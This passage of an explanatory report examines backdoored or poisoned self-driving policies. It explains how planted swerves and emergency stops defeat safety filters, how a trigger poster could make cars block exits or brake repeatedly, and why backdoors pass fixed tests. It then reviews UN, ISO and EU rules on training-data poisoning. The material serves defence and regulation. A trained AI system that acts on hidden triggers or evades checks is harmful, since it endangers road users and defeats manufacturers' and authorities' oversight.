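At 5 km/h, stopping is nearly always safer than continuing, and simple distance sensors can cover the 0.6 m the car needs to stop. At 50 km/h, the filter has to recognise obstacles more than 23 m away. That usually takes cameras, radar or lidar, and the software that interprets their data may itself contain a neural network. The car also has 100 times as much kinetic energy, so a late reaction does more harm.

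Braking does little against a planted swerve. A car turning with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² crosses 1 m of free space beside it in 0.63 s. By then the brakes have acted for a third of a second, and the car is still moving at about 44 km/h. A filter could lengthen the crossing time to 1 s by limiting sideways acceleration to 2 m/s², but that limit would also stop the policy from swerving around a child.

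A planted emergency stop is even harder to block. Chen and colleagues trained their agent to brake hard as two cars passed. A filter that could cancel this braking could also cancel a necessary stop, so engineers would be reluctant to let it override the brakes.

Road filters also depend on assumptions about other drivers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances, assumes a maximum braking rate for the car in front. In a simplified version that ignores any acceleration during the response delay, if two cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the one in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 12.1 m to stop. The car behind needs 23.5 m, including the distance it covers during the delay, so the required gap is 11.4 m. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, that gap is about 12 m too short.

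The filter cannot prevent every collision in a car park. A person can step out from behind a pillar closer than the stopping distance, and the sensors may miss a low kerb or a trolley's overhanging handle. The filter also does nothing about bad parking that involves no collision. A planted cue could make the car stop across a fire exit or block the only ramp, and the filter would allow every command along the way. An attacker who wants to stop traffic in a car park might even use the filter to do it, by planting behaviour that makes it brake repeatedly. The maker should therefore record each intervention with the camera images. If the filter intervenes in many cars at the same poster, that is good evidence of a backdoor or an ordinary fault, either of which needs fixing.

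### What approval authorities require

Few of these safeguards appear by name in the rules for approving a car. UN Regulation 155, the vehicle cybersecurity regulation in force since January 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks during development, production and use. The manufacturer must also show how it handles risks from suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes software designed to enable an attack and software manipulated before an update, and a poisoned policy could fall under both. The regulation doesn't mention machine learning, training data or simulators, so the manufacturer and the authority that reviews its risk analysis largely decide whether to consider them.

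ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is a voluntary standard that describes the engineering work behind such a system. It calls for customers and suppliers to agree on who is responsible for which security tasks. It also requires a company to manage tools that can influence a product's cybersecurity, and a training simulator fits that description. Like the regulation, it has no requirements specific to training data.

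ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, treats a dataset much like a component, with requirements, checks and maintenance. Its stated scope is errors and insufficiencies in AI systems, so deliberate tampering falls mainly to cybersecurity engineering. Its approach to datasets also fits a policy trained on recordings better than one that generates its own experience in a simulator.

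Of the texts discussed here, only the EU AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against manipulation of the training data and of pretrained components. It doesn't mention simulators, and it is debatable whether a simulator that generates experience counts as a "training data set". Article 15 doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles, which belong to a group of products covered by only a few of the Act's articles. The European Commission does have to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules on AI safety components, but car makers have to meet the poisoning provision only as far as those rules adopt it.

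The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself in a designated facility. Its conditions for simulation concern the simulators that the manufacturer uses to validate the system, so a policy could be trained in a poisoned simulator and still pass validation in a high-quality one.

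New UN rules take a similar approach. In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two versions, because countries belong to different treaties:

| | UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Parties to a 1958 agreement, including the EU and Japan | Parties to a 1998 agreement, including the US, Canada and China |
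| Effect | Each country accepts the others' approvals | Each country decides how to adopt it in national law |
| Who reviews the safety evidence | A type-approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the text counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the rules are expected to take effect in January 2027 and don't cover assisted driving, so a parking system that relies on the driver's supervision falls outside them.

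Both versions require a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on fixed tests. That could help against backdoors, because a policy with a backdoor tends to pass fixed tests.

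The outline in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, includes the environment in which the manufacturer tested the system but has no separate item for the environment in which the system learned. Draft guidance on the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also treats the credibility of simulation as part of testing. An authority could still ask about training under safety management, which covers how the manufacturer developed the system. It could request details of the simulator's origin, the dataset records and the log of mismatched steps as evidence for the safety case.

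Approval also has to cover retraining. Separate UN guidance on AI in vehicles, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that software updates not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. A poisoned update might not trigger this rule, because a successful backdoor leaves normal driving almost unchanged. The manufacturer would need to repeat its own checks on the training for every update, including those too small to need a new approval.
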